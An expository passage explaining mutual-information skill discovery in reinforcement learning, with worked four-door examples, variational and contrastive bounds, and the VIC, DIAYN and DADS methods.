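# Mutual-information skill discovery and its relation to empowerment

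## Agents, skills and mutual information

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. People usually specify the reward before training, but the environment is often available before the task is chosen. A simulated robot can practise for a long time before anyone has decided whether it should carry boxes or climb stairs, and it is not obvious what it should learn in the meantime. One answer is mutual-information skill discovery, in which the agent learns a set of behaviours, called skills, that lead to situations so different that an observer could tell from the situation which skill was running.

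*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) lists several practical reasons for learning skills without a reward. An agent can often practise with almost no human effort, while a reward that depends on human judgement takes somebody's time. In some tasks the agent gets no reward until it happens to reach the goal. Designing a reward that produces the intended behaviour is hard, and in an unfamiliar environment the designer may not know which tasks are possible. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) describes the usual routine, which has two stages. The agent first practises without any outside reward. It is then given a task with a reward and continues training from one chosen skill, ideally for much less time than it would have needed from scratch.

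Besides skills, an agent could use the practice stage to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions, or a compact way of representing what it observes. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) discuss skill learning alongside both in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, divides the field by whether the agent is rewarded for learning about its environment (curiosity) or for mastering new things to do in it (competence). Skill discovery falls under competence.

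The approach grew out of research on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its future, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the agent's behaviour, later took it up. Mohamed and Rezende (2015) used action sequences fixed in advance, while *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) used behaviour that reacts to each new state.

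### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary is easiest to learn with a toy environment called the four-door world. The agent starts in a hall with four doors, A, B, C and D, each leading to a separate room, and can go through any of them in one step. It can walk back out of rooms A, B and C, but the door to room D locks permanently behind it.

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. The four-door world has five states, the hall and the four rooms. An action is what the agent does in a state, such as going through door B. The transition dynamics, written p(s′|s,a), give the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. In the four-door world every such probability is 0 or 1, but a robot's foot may slip, so the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state and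 action. An environment with this property and a reward is a Markov decision process. Skill discovery uses states, actions and dynamics of this kind, but no reward.

A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory. An episode is one run, from a starting state until the environment resets.

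When there is a reward, the agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Most methods discount this sum by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the faster route has a slightly higher return. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to an interaction with an expected length of about two seconds.

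Discounting also gives a compact way to describe where a policy spends its time. The state occupancy of a policy π is

ρ^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P_t(s),

where P_t(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent walks from the hall into room D at the first step. It is in the hall at step 0 and in room D ever after, so its occupancy is 0.1 for the hall and 0.9 for room D.

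For any reward that depends only on the state, the expected return times 1 − γ equals the average reward under the occupancy. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in room D, the policy just described has a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which is the occupancy of room D. A policy's occupancy therefore determines its expected return on every task of this kind. This is why Eysenbach and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, could represent each policy by its occupancy alone. The restriction to state-based rewards excludes little, since one can always include the previous action in the state.

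### What counts as a skill

To learn many behaviours at once, researchers usually train a single neural network that takes an extra input z, the skill code, so the policy becomes π(a|s,z). A skill is the policy that results from holding z at one value. Both *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) and *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) define it this way.

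The code z may be a label from a finite list or a vector of real numbers. In the standard set-up, which *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) also follows, the training program draws z from a fixed distribution p(z), the skill prior, at the start of each episode and keeps it constant throughout. Before training, no value of z stands for a behavior such as running or jumping, and the network may well ignore z. Training has to connect z to what happens in the episode.

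When z is held constant, the agent's actions still depend on its current state, so the agent can take a different route under the same skill if its foot slips.

A skill in this sense has no rule for when to stop, unlike an option, which Sutton and colleagues set out in 1999. Murphy describes an option as having an initiation set (the states in which it may begin), a policy, and a termination probability β(s), the chance that it finishes on reaching state s. Walking to the door and then stopping is an option, whereas walking north can be a skill that runs until the episode ends. Some methods fall between the two. In *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer*, for example, Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) hold each code for a fixed number of steps and then choose another.

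The literature does not consistently distinguish "options" from "skills". Gregor and colleagues call their learned behaviours options, which fits because their policies include a special action that ends the behaviour. In robotics, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) uses "skill" for a behaviour with a termination rule, and notes that it may stop because it succeeded, ran out of time or failed. The difference matters when behaviours are chained together, because a planner has to predict both where each option will end and how long it will take, while the duration of a fixed-length skill is known beforehand.

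### Measuring uncertainty

Training skills that an observer can tell apart requires a measure of how distinguishable they are, and information theory provides one. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) founded the field as a theory of how accurately a receiver can reproduce a sender's message. In skill discovery, the skill code is the message, the environment is the channel that carries it, and the state is the channel's output.

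Entropy measures how uncertain a random variable is. For a variable Z with probabilities p(z),

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats, each about 1.44 bits, if they are natural. If the skill prior gives four skills a probability of 1/4 each, the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the maximum for four skills. With probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 it is 1.75 bits, and if the training program always picks the same skill it is 0. A long log of which skill ran in each of N episodes compresses to about N × H(Z) bits, a result that *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) derives by counting the likely messages. A log of 1,000 episodes therefore takes roughly 2,000 bits in the even case and 1,750 in the uneven one.

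Conditional entropy, H(Z|S), is the average uncertainty about Z that remains after seeing S. Let S be the room the agent is in after one step, and suppose that skill 1 takes door A, skill 2 takes door B, and skills 3 and 4 both take door C. An observer who finds the agent in room A or B knows which skill ran. In room C, skills 3 and 4 are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The agent is in room C half of the time, so H(Z|S) = ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits.

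Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before looking and the uncertainty after:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

Swapping S and Z doesn't change the mutual information. The calculation below uses the four-door world, where the four skills are equally likely and S is the room the agent is in after one step.

| What the four skills do | H(Z\|S), bits | I(S;Z), bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes a different door | 0 | 2 |
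| Two take doors A and B, the other two both take C | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Each takes its own door 70% of the time, and each other door 10% of the time | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| All pick a door at random | 2 | 0 |

Four skills that each take a different door carry 2 bits of mutual information, because the room identifies the skill. Four skills that all pick doors at random carry 0 bits, even though the agent visits the same rooms equally often. Varied behavior adds mutual information only when it depends on the skill. If each skill takes its own door 70% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other three, an observer who sees the room can guess the skill correctly 70% of the time. Yet more than two thirds of the 2 bits are lost, because each room leaves all four skills possible. An objective built on mutual information therefore heavily penalizes unreliable skills.

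### Distance from the average skill

The same quantity has a second reading, which needs one more definition. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution P is from another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log [P(s)/Q(s)].

Witten explains the divergence D(P‖Q) through an observer who believes Q when the truth is P. The probability under Q of what the observer sees shrinks with the number of observations N roughly as 2 to the power −N × D(P‖Q). Suppose the agent runs a skill that always takes door A, and the observer believes that all four doors are equally likely. The divergence is log₂ (1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits. After ten episodes, the probability of the record under Q is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and the observer should reject the theory.

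The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can change when P and Q are swapped. If the agent picks doors at random but the observer believes that it always takes door A, a single visit to room B proves the observer wrong, and the divergence is infinite.

Mutual information is an average of such divergences. Write ρ(s|z) for the distribution of states under skill z and ρ(s) for the average over all skills. Then, in the form that Eysenbach and colleagues used in 2021,

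I(S;Z) = average over z of D(ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ(s)).

When each skill takes its own door, the average distribution is 1/4 for each room, and each skill's distribution diverges from it by 2 bits, so the mean divergence is 2 bits. When all skills choose at random, each skill's distribution equals the average, so the mean is 0. Mutual information cannot be negative because no divergence is negative, and it is zero only if the state and the skill code are independent. Training to maximize mutual information pushes each skill's states away from the average of all the skills.

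### What the number depends on

The number of bits depends on what S stands for. Suppose that each skill walks through its own door and stays in the room, and that S is now a state drawn from the occupancy, with γ = 0.9. One draw in ten lands on the hall, where every skill begins, and reveals nothing about which skill is running. The information falls from 2 bits to 1.8, although the skills have not changed. The whole trajectory can carry more information than the final state, because it distinguishes a skill that visits room B before settling in room A from one that goes straight to A. In general, observing more never reduces the information, a property that Witten calls monotonicity.

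The mutual information also depends on the skill prior, which is how often the agent picks each skill. Gregor and colleagues consider three options, of which the first always leads to one state and the other two always lead to another. If the agent picks each option a third of the time, the mutual information between option and final state is 0.92 bits. It rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two final states, if the agent picks the first option half the time and divides the other half between the remaining two in any proportion.

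The lock on room D does not affect the 2 bits. The four skills would carry the same information if room D were open, because the calculation depends only on whether the rooms differ, not on what the agent can do once inside. The lock matters only for a different starting point. If the agent starts inside room D, every skill leaves it there, so any number of skills carry 0 bits.

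## Forward and reverse forms of the objective

Both forms of the objective follow from writing mutual information in terms of p(s,z), the probability that a state and a skill code occur together:

I(S;Z) = Σ p(s,z) log [p(s,z) / (p(s) p(z))].

The mutual information between states S and skills Z is the average of log p(s,z) − log p(s) − log p(z), and the joint probability p(s,z) can be factored in two ways. Substituting p(s) p(z|s) cancels p(s) and leaves the average of log p(z|s) − log p(z), which is the reverse form, H(Z) − H(Z|S). Substituting p(z) p(s|z) cancels p(z) and leaves the average of log p(s|z) − log p(s), which is the forward form, H(S) − H(S|Z).

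The forms agree for every pair of state and skill, because Bayes' rule makes p(z|s)/p(z) equal to p(s|z)/p(s), but their entropies can differ. In the four-door world, suppose the agent picks at random between doors A and B under skill 1, and between C and D under skill 2. The reverse form gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit, since there are two equally likely skills and the skill can always be inferred from the room. The forward form gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit, since four rooms are equally likely and knowing the skill leaves two of them possible.

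An agent that doesn't know the transition dynamics can't evaluate either form directly. In the reverse form, only p(z|s) is unknown, because the training program sets p(z). A classifier can learn p(z|s) if the codes come from a finite list. In the forward form, both p(s|z) and p(s) are unknown, and both are distributions over states, which are hard to model when a state is a camera image or a long list of joint angles. Gregor and colleagues preferred the reverse form because computing the overall distribution of final states means summing over every option. But a model of p(s|z) predicts where a skill will lead, and Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019) chose the forward form in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (DADS) so that a planner could use those predictions.

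With exact probabilities the choice of form would make no difference. With learned ones it does, because the errors behave differently.

### The Barber–Agakov bound

Let q(z|s) be a discriminator, a learned guess at which skill produced state s. Whatever its quality,

log p(z|s) = log q(z|s) + log [p(z|s) / q(z|s)].

Averaging over the states and skills that occur, and adding H(Z), gives

I(S;Z) = H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)] + E[D(p(z|s) ‖ q(z|s))],

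where E stands for the average. The last term is an expected KL divergence, so it is never negative, and dropping it leaves a lower bound:

I(S;Z) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)].

Barber and Agakov published this bound in 2003, and *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) applied it to empowerment. Its practical advantage is that the agent can estimate the average from its own experience without knowing the transition probabilities, because they only determine which samples occur.

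Take two equally likely skills. Each reaches its own state with probability 0.9 and the other skill's state with probability 0.1. Then H(Z) is 1 bit, H(Z|S) is 0.469 bits, and the mutual information is 0.531 bits. Now suppose the discriminator is too cautious and gives the more likely skill a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9. The bound becomes

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.7 + 0.1 log₂ 0.3 = 0.363 bits.

The shortfall is 0.168 bits, which is exactly the KL divergence between the true posterior (0.9, 0.1) and the learned one (0.7, 0.3).

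Overconfidence can loosen the bound more. A discriminator that assigns a probability of 0.99 gives a bound of 0.323 bits, and one that assigns 0.9999 gives −0.33 bits. The negative bound is valid but useless, because mutual information is never below zero.

The bound also gives an intrinsic reward, log q(z|s) − log p(z). With the cautious discriminator, the reward is 0.49 bits when the agent reaches its own skill's state and −0.74 bits when it reaches the other state. The average is again 0.363 bits.

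Supervised learning raises the bound by improving the discriminator, which brings the bound closer to the mutual information. Reinforcement learning raises it by changing the policy, which can increase the mutual information itself. In the example, improving the discriminator alone can raise the bound from 0.363 to 0.531 bits without changing either skill. A rising training curve is therefore weak evidence that the agent has gained any control.

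### Two unknowns in the forward form

The same derivation works for a learned model q(s|z) of the states that each skill reaches:

I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(s|z)] − E[log p(s)].

The gap is the expected KL divergence between p(s|z) and q(s|z). In the two-skill example, a model that gives 0.7 instead of 0.9 again yields 0.363 bits. However, this assumes that p(s) is known. Replacing it with a second learned model, q(s), gives

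E[log q(s|z) − log q(s)] = I(S;Z) − E[D(p(s|z) ‖ q(s|z))] + D(p(s) ‖ q(s)).

The new error has the opposite sign and makes the estimate too high. Both states in the example have a true probability of 0.5. If q(s) instead assigns them 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.853 bits even with a perfect model of each skill, while the true value is 0.531 bits. If q(s) assigns 0.95 and 0.05, the estimate rises to 1.73 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for two skills.

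Sharma and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that any approximation of the marginal gives an inequality in the wrong direction. They approximate it by averaging the learned skill model over codes from the prior. They draw 500 codes when the code is continuous, and can sum over all of them when the set is finite.

In the finite case, if q(s) is the exact average of q(s|z) over the prior, then p(z) q(s|z)/q(s) is itself a discriminator by Bayes' rule, so the Barber–Agakov bound applies again. DADS aims to maximize I(S′;Z|S), the information that the next state carries about the skill once the current state is known. But the full average only guarantees a lower bound on I(S,S′;Z), which also includes the information that the current state carries about the skill.

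Suppose one skill always stays in room A and another always stays in room B. The current room determines the next one, so I(S′;Z|S) is zero. But the model has not been trained on either skill in the other's room, so its predictions for those cases can be anything. If it wrongly predicts that each skill would leave the other's room, the reward is one bit.

Drawing codes at random biases the estimate further upward. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that, when the conditional distribution is known exactly, including the current sample in the average gives a lower bound on the information, while leaving it out gives an upper bound. DADS leaves the current sample out. Campos and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the distribution over states before learning any skills, so they don't need to approximate it while the skills change.

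### Contrastive bounds

Contrastive methods don't need a model whose probabilities add up to 1. They train a network to produce a score f(s,z) that is high when state and code belong together. The most common version is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018. For each state, the program takes the code that really produced it, z₁, and adds K − 1 decoy codes. It then compares the score of the true code with the average score of all K:

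I(S;Z) ≥ E[log (e^f(s,z₁) / ((1/K) Σ_k e^f(s,z_k)))].

Poole and colleagues gave the first proof that this is a lower bound. The true code also appears in the denominator, so the ratio can't exceed K, the number of candidates, and the bound can't exceed log K. It is therefore at most 2 bits with 4 candidates and 8 bits with 256, however much the agent can control.

The bound can also be loose when the mutual information does not exceed that ceiling. For example, four skills that each use a different door carry exactly 2 bits. With K = 4, each of the three decoys has a one-in-four chance of being the same skill as the true code, in which case no score can separate the two. The comparison gives 2 bits if no decoy matches (probability 0.42), 1 bit if one matches (also 0.42), 0.42 bits if two match (0.14), and zero if all three match. The average is 1.32 bits even with the best possible score,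 and it rises to 1.97 bits with K = 64.

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE never reaches a positive mutual information at any finite K. They also state that InfoNCE can estimate 2 bits as at most 1.19 bits when K = 4 and 1.93 bits when K = 64. The four-door skills exceed both figures, so those ceilings can't be right, but the general conclusion stands.

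An inaccurate estimate may still be a good training signal. Ryu and colleagues built a corrected version of InfoNCE that measures information much more accurately but found that it did not produce better representations for later tasks. Their experiments were on representation learning, so the result is only suggestive for skill discovery. For skill discovery, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (*Can a MISL Fly?*, 2024) train state representations with a close relative of InfoNCE that leaves the true code out of the denominator.

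### How much control can anyone measure?

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on methods that estimate a lower bound on the mutual information of two variables from N samples. If the estimate has a 99% probability of not exceeding the true mutual information, whatever the underlying distribution, then for N of at least 50 it is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, with probability at least 96%. Such a method can therefore certify about 47 bits with a million samples, and would need roughly 90 trillion to certify 100 bits. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) expresses the limit as a sample size that grows exponentially with the mutual information.

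The proof uses the fact that mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so certifying a lot of information means certifying a lot of entropy. If a distribution has an enormous number of rare states, N samples are unlikely to contain any of them twice. The same is true of an artificial distribution that spreads the rare states' probability evenly over a list whose length is a large multiple of N². Samples from the two distributions look alike, but the entropy of the artificial one is only about 2 log N plus a constant. A method that must be correct for both distributions therefore can't certify more entropy than that for either.

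Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* that the exponential cost falls on estimators with no formula for either marginal distribution. The problem is therefore less serious for skill discovery, where p(z) is known because the program sets it.

To see the difference, suppose the skill code is 100 coin flips and the agent copies them onto 100 switches. A discriminator that reads the switches and assigns slightly less than full probability to its predictions can certify more than 90 bits from a thousand fresh episodes. With a short list of skills, the limit has no effect. Fifty skills carry at most 5.6 bits, and the limit is already above 18 bits at N = 50.

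The limit does matter to someone who has only recordings of an agent's behaviour and doesn't know how its choices were distributed, because they can't certify a very large amount of control without further assumptions. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating H(S) and H(S|Z) separately with learned models and subtracting the second from the first. This is the forward form with both parts approximated, so it guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound, but it did better than the lower bounds in their synthetic tests.

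A low value of the lower bound is harder to interpret than a high one, because it may mean that the agent has little control, that the discriminator is poor, or that K is too small. We would need an upper bound to rule out large control, and the standard one requires the exact p(s|z), which depends on the unknown dynamics. A low value is therefore no evidence that an agent is harmless or incapable.

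Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) faced these issues in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, where they used InfoNCE to estimate how much an agent's actions reveal about later observations. Their estimate is the difference between two learned scores, and they note that a finite K can bias it. They therefore tested it on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which are small enough to calculate the exact values directly. The rank correlation with the exact values was between 0.80 and 0.94. This is good evidence that the method can rank situations by how much influence the agent has, but much weaker evidence that any single estimate is accurate in bits.

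### What counts as a different skill

The identities and bounds above hold for any outcome variable used in place of S, but the choice of variable determines which behaviours count as different. The table below compares three pairs of equally likely skills.

- **Stay:** one skill goes to room A and stays, the other goes to room B and stays, for ten moves in all.
- **Loop:** both skills walk whole laps around a square from the same corner, in opposite directions.
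- **Order:** one skill visits room A, then room B, then returns to the hall. The other visits B first.

For states and transitions, the calculation uses one randomly chosen move from the episode, and "state" means the state before that move.

| Outcome variable | Stay, bits | Loop, bits | Order, bits | Method and form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 0 | 0 | Variational intrinsic control, reverse |
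| Every visited state | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | DIAYN, reverse |
| Next state, given the current one | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | DADS, forward |
| Current and next state together | 1 | 1 | 0 | Zheng and colleagues, reverse with a contrastive bound |
| Whole trajectory | 1 | 1 | 1 | VALOR, reverse |

*Diversity is All You Need* introduced DIAYN. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced VALOR to learn skills such as moving in a circle, as well as going to a particular place. DADS gives almost no reward for the Stay pair, because once the agent is in a room, its next state no longer depends on the skill. Telling the Order pair apart requires the whole trajectory.

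A richer outcome variable also gives the agent more ways to satisfy the objective without doing anything interesting. If the trajectory included actions, the agent could encode the skill in them without changing the world. Achiam and colleagues therefore hide the actions from VALOR's discriminator and give it only the changes between 11 evenly spaced observations, so it cannot distinguish two skills that stand still in different poses. In their comparison, the three reverse-form methods performed about equally well on the available measures. VALOR found some qualitatively different behaviours, and DIAYN learned faster because it receives a reward at every step. *UpSkill* (2026) applies the idea to language models, aiming to make a model's repeated attempts at a problem differ from one another.

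The literature applies the labels in the last column less consistently. *COLLIE* (2026) counts DADS as forward, along with two later methods, APS and CIC. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* also places contrastive skill discovery under the forward form, because those methods explicitly raise H(S) to improve exploration. A contrastive score can be used with either form, so the label indicates which entropy a method is designed to change more than which bound it uses.

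DIAYN and VALOR run one skill per episode and then reset, so the agent is not penalized for ending in the locked room D. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (Božić, Tadić and Nikolić, 2022) contrasts this with variational intrinsic control, which can start the next option wherever the last one ended, so an agent that locked itself in would receive less reward from then on.

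## Three methods: variational intrinsic control, DIAYN and DADS

Variational intrinsic control (VIC), DIAYN and DADS all train skills by repeating the same cycle. The training program picks a skill, the agent runs it, and a learned model scores how well the outcome matches the skill. The program then trains the policy with that score as the reward and trains the model on the new experience. The table shows where the methods differ.

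| | VIC (2016) | DIAYN (2018) | DADS (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | The skill, from the first and final states | The skill, from a single state | The next state, from the current state and the skill |
| When the reward arrives | Once, when the skill ends | At every step | At every step |
| Skill prior | Learned | Fixed and uniform | Fixed and uniform |
| When the skill ends | When the policy chooses to stop | When the episode ends | When the episode ends |

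Newer methods have overtaken all three, but several of them keep this cycle and change only one part of it.

### Variational intrinsic control

Gregor and colleagues proposed two versions of VIC, one with explicit skill codes and one without. In the explicit version, the prior can depend on the state s₀ where the skill starts, so it has the form p(z|s₀). Božić and colleagues write out one round of training, which goes as follows:

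1. The program draws a code z from p(z|s₀).
2. The agent follows the policy π(a|s,z) until it chooses a special stopping action, which leaves it in a final state s_f.
3. The agent receives the reward log q(z|s₀,s_f) − log p(z|s₀), where q is the discriminator.
4. Supervised learning adjusts the discriminator so that it gives z a higher probability after this outcome.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward.
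6. The program makes z more likely under the prior if the reward was higher than usual for s₀, and less likely if it was lower.

With a uniform prior over N skills, the reward is log N if the discriminator identifies the skill with certainty. If it can only narrow the skill down to m equally likely candidates, the reward is log(N/m), where N/m is the number of groups of skills it can tell apart. The "usual" reward in step 6 is a learned average for each starting state, so it also estimates how much control the agent has from that state.

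In their first test, Gregor and colleagues used 30 skills in a small grid, where a random push followed one in five steps. They kept the prior uniform, and each skill learned to travel to its own patch of the grid, but this worked only with a simple linear model. When they substituted neural networks, training failed until they alternated between updating the policy and updating the reward, keeping the other fixed. With continuous codes, only some runs succeeded.

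They suggest two reasons. First, the reward is noisy and keeps changing because it depends on a discriminator that is still learning. Second, the agent has little incentive to explore. With 30 skills, a state that reveals the skill gives a reward of up to 3.4 nats. In an unfamiliar state, the reward is zero if the discriminator gives every skill the same probability, and −3.5 nats if it gives the true skill a probability of only 0.001. The agent therefore tends to stay where the discriminator can already identify the skill, even if going further would eventually allow more distinguishable skills.

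### Using actions instead of codes

The implicit version of VIC has no skill code. One network, the policy π^p, chooses each action from what the agent has observed so far. A second network, π^q, also receives the final observation and estimates which action the agent took at each step. The reward is the sum over the episode of

log π^q(action) − log π^p(action).

An action therefore earns a reward if knowing where the agent ended up makes that action easier to infer.

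Suppose the hall of the four-door world also has a hatch into room A, and the agent picks among the five exits at random. If the agent ends in room B, it must have taken door B, and the reward is log₂(1 ÷ 0.2) = 2.32 bits. If it ends in room A, it may have used either the door or the hatch, and the reward is only log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.2) = 1.32 bits. Training therefore makes the agent choose doors B, C and D more often. Once all four rooms are equally likely, every exit gives a reward of 2 bits, and changing the probabilities further can't raise the average.

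This version is easier to train because an action has an effect from the start, while a skill code has no effect until the policy has learned to respond to it. The inference network can learn from any trajectory, including a random one, so Gregor and colleagues added episodes with more random actions and trained only π^q on them.

They tested the implicit version in four environments:

| Environment | Actions per episode | Information, nats | Equivalent number of states |
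|---|---|---|---|
| 25×25 grid with four rooms | 25 | 6.0 | 403 |
| Simulated 3D world, seen through 40×40 images | 12 | 5.4 | 221 |
| 6×6 grid with three blocks to push | 15 | 7.1 | about 1,200 |
| Pair of handwritten digits | 10 | 4.6 | 99.5 |

The last column is e raised to the number of nats. This is the number of equally likely, perfectly distinguishable final states that would carry the same information, not the number of states the agent visited.

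In the four-room grid, an agent that moves at random rarely gets through the narrow doors in 25 steps. The trained agent went straight through them, and its final positions covered the reachable cells almost evenly. The block world has only 36 cells, so the agent's own position can account for at most 3.6 of the 7.1 nats. At least 3.5 nats must come from moving the blocks. The agent learned to move itself first and to use the blocks later.

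In the digit world, the agent sees an image of two handwritten digits and can raise or lower either one, with 9 wrapping round to 0. Each change brings up a random handwritten example of the new digit. There are 60,000² possible images, but the agent can control only which of the 100 digit pairs appears. It reached 4.6 nats, which is essentially the maximum, ln 100. The agent had no labels, so it had to learn which images showed the same digit by acting on them. In another test, Gregor and colleagues added two objects that wandered around the four-room grid at random, and the agent reached the same amount of information as before. This suggests that the objective can separate what an agent controls from other changes in its environment.

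They also ran a small test of whether practice helps an agent learn a task in a 15×15 four-room grid. After the agent had practised without a task reward, they placed a reward in one cell and trained on a mixture of the intrinsic and task rewards, giving the task reward 30 times the weight. The agent learned to collect the reward much faster than it did without practice.

### When the environment is random

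These environments respond predictably to the agent's actions, apart from the choice of handwriting. Kwon (2020) showed in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* that implicit VIC can go wrong in environments that respond unpredictably. Kwon treats the whole trajectory as the skill, so in these environments a skill includes chance events as well as the agent's choices. The full mutual information between trajectory and final state includes a term for those events, which the original reward omits.

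Kwon corrected the method by adding learned models of the transitions. In deterministic worlds, including the 25×25 grid, the original and corrected versions did equally well. In a 15×15 grid with random movement and 35 small rooms, the original version failed to reach the distant rooms, while a corrected version reached all of them. When one room held a large task reward, the corrected version learned the best strategy and the original learned a worse one.

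The correction improves coverage, but the quantity it maximizes is a poor measure of control. Since the trajectory always determines the final state, the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the final state. An agent whose only button sends it to one of four rooms with equal probability would therefore score 2 bits under the corrected objective, although it has no choice to make. Its original reward is zero, which is correct as a measure of the agent's influence.

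### DIAYN

Eysenbach and colleagues set out to make skill discovery work on simulated robots, and began from an objective with three parts:

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S),

where A is the action. The first part asks for skills that an observer can recognize from the states they visit. The second asks for varied actions across all the skills together. The third subtracts whatever the actions reveal about the skill beyond what the state already shows, so that a skill can't make itself recognizable through actions that have no visible effect. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of how hard a robot arm squeezes a cup that doesn't move.

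The last term equals H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z), so H(A|S) cancels and the objective becomes

H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z).

This form is easier to train on. A uniform prior maximizes H(Z), so the prior can stay fixed during training. A discriminator estimates H(Z|S), as in VIC. The last term rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible.

At the start of each episode, the program draws a code z from the uniform prior p(z). After every step, the agent receives the reward log q(z|s′) − log p(z), where q(z|s′) is the probability the discriminator assigns to the code given the new state s′. The policy learns from this reward through soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that adds a bonus for random actions, while the discriminator learns to identify the code from s′. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

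The term −log p(z) is a constant, equal to 3.9 nats with 50 skills. It does not affect which skills are recognizable, but it does affect whether longer episodes earn more reward. Without it, the reward could never be above zero, so the agent would do best to end the episode quickly. Adding it makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, which is why the one-legged hopper learns to avoid falling.

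### Random actions and the fixed prior

The bonus for random actions is meant to push skills apart, because a skill can act randomly and remain recognizable only if it keeps well away from the states of other skills. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with five skills for a point moving in a box. With a small bonus, the skills travelled far in different directions but left much of the box unvisited. A larger bonus made each skill cover a wider area, and an even larger one made the skills hard to tell apart. In their robot experiments, they multiplied the action entropy by 0.1.

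The bonus also affects how skills divide up a space. Near a border, a random step could take the agent into another skill's region, so the agent has to restrict its actions there. The objective therefore favours divisions with short borders, for example at a doorway between two rooms.

Fixing the prior keeps training from concentrating on a few skills, which can happen with VIC's learned prior. Suppose the discriminator gives the correct answer an average log-probability of −0.1 nats for one skill and −2 nats for another. The best prior at that moment draws the first skill nearly seven times as often. The weaker skill then gets less practice and is unlikely to catch up. Eysenbach and colleagues tracked the effective number of skills, e^H(Z), which is 50 when all 50 skills are equally likely. Learning the prior reduced this number about tenfold. They added the learned prior to DIAYN for this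 comparison, so it shows the effect of the prior but doesn't test the original VIC code.

DIAYN can learn skills that pass through the same place, even though it scores every state. In one experiment, the agent started in a narrow hallway that led to a large room. The skills shared the hallway and separated in the room, because the rewards in the room made up for the unrewarded steps in the hallway.

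### What DIAYN's skills could do

The main experiments used three simulated robots. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and scoot along on its nose. The hopper learned to hop in both directions, balance and dive. The four-legged ant learned to walk along various curved paths, turn in place and flip onto its back.

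Each robot's standard task is running forward. This training didn't use the reward for that task, but several half-cheetah and hopper skills still scored well on it. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000, while algorithms trained directly on the task score between 1,000 and 3,000. But some of these skills kept the robot standing still for the whole episode, so a score of 1,000 doesn't show that it had learned to hop.

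The ant rarely learned a skill that ran forward well, because most of its skills moved in arcs. No skill scored above 1,000, which is roughly what an untrained ant gets for staying upright and doing nothing. The results were clearer on two simpler problems. None of the 50 skills could balance a pole on a moving cart at first, but about half could by the end of training. Training also produced some skills that drove an underpowered car up a hill, which requires rocking back and forth to build up speed.

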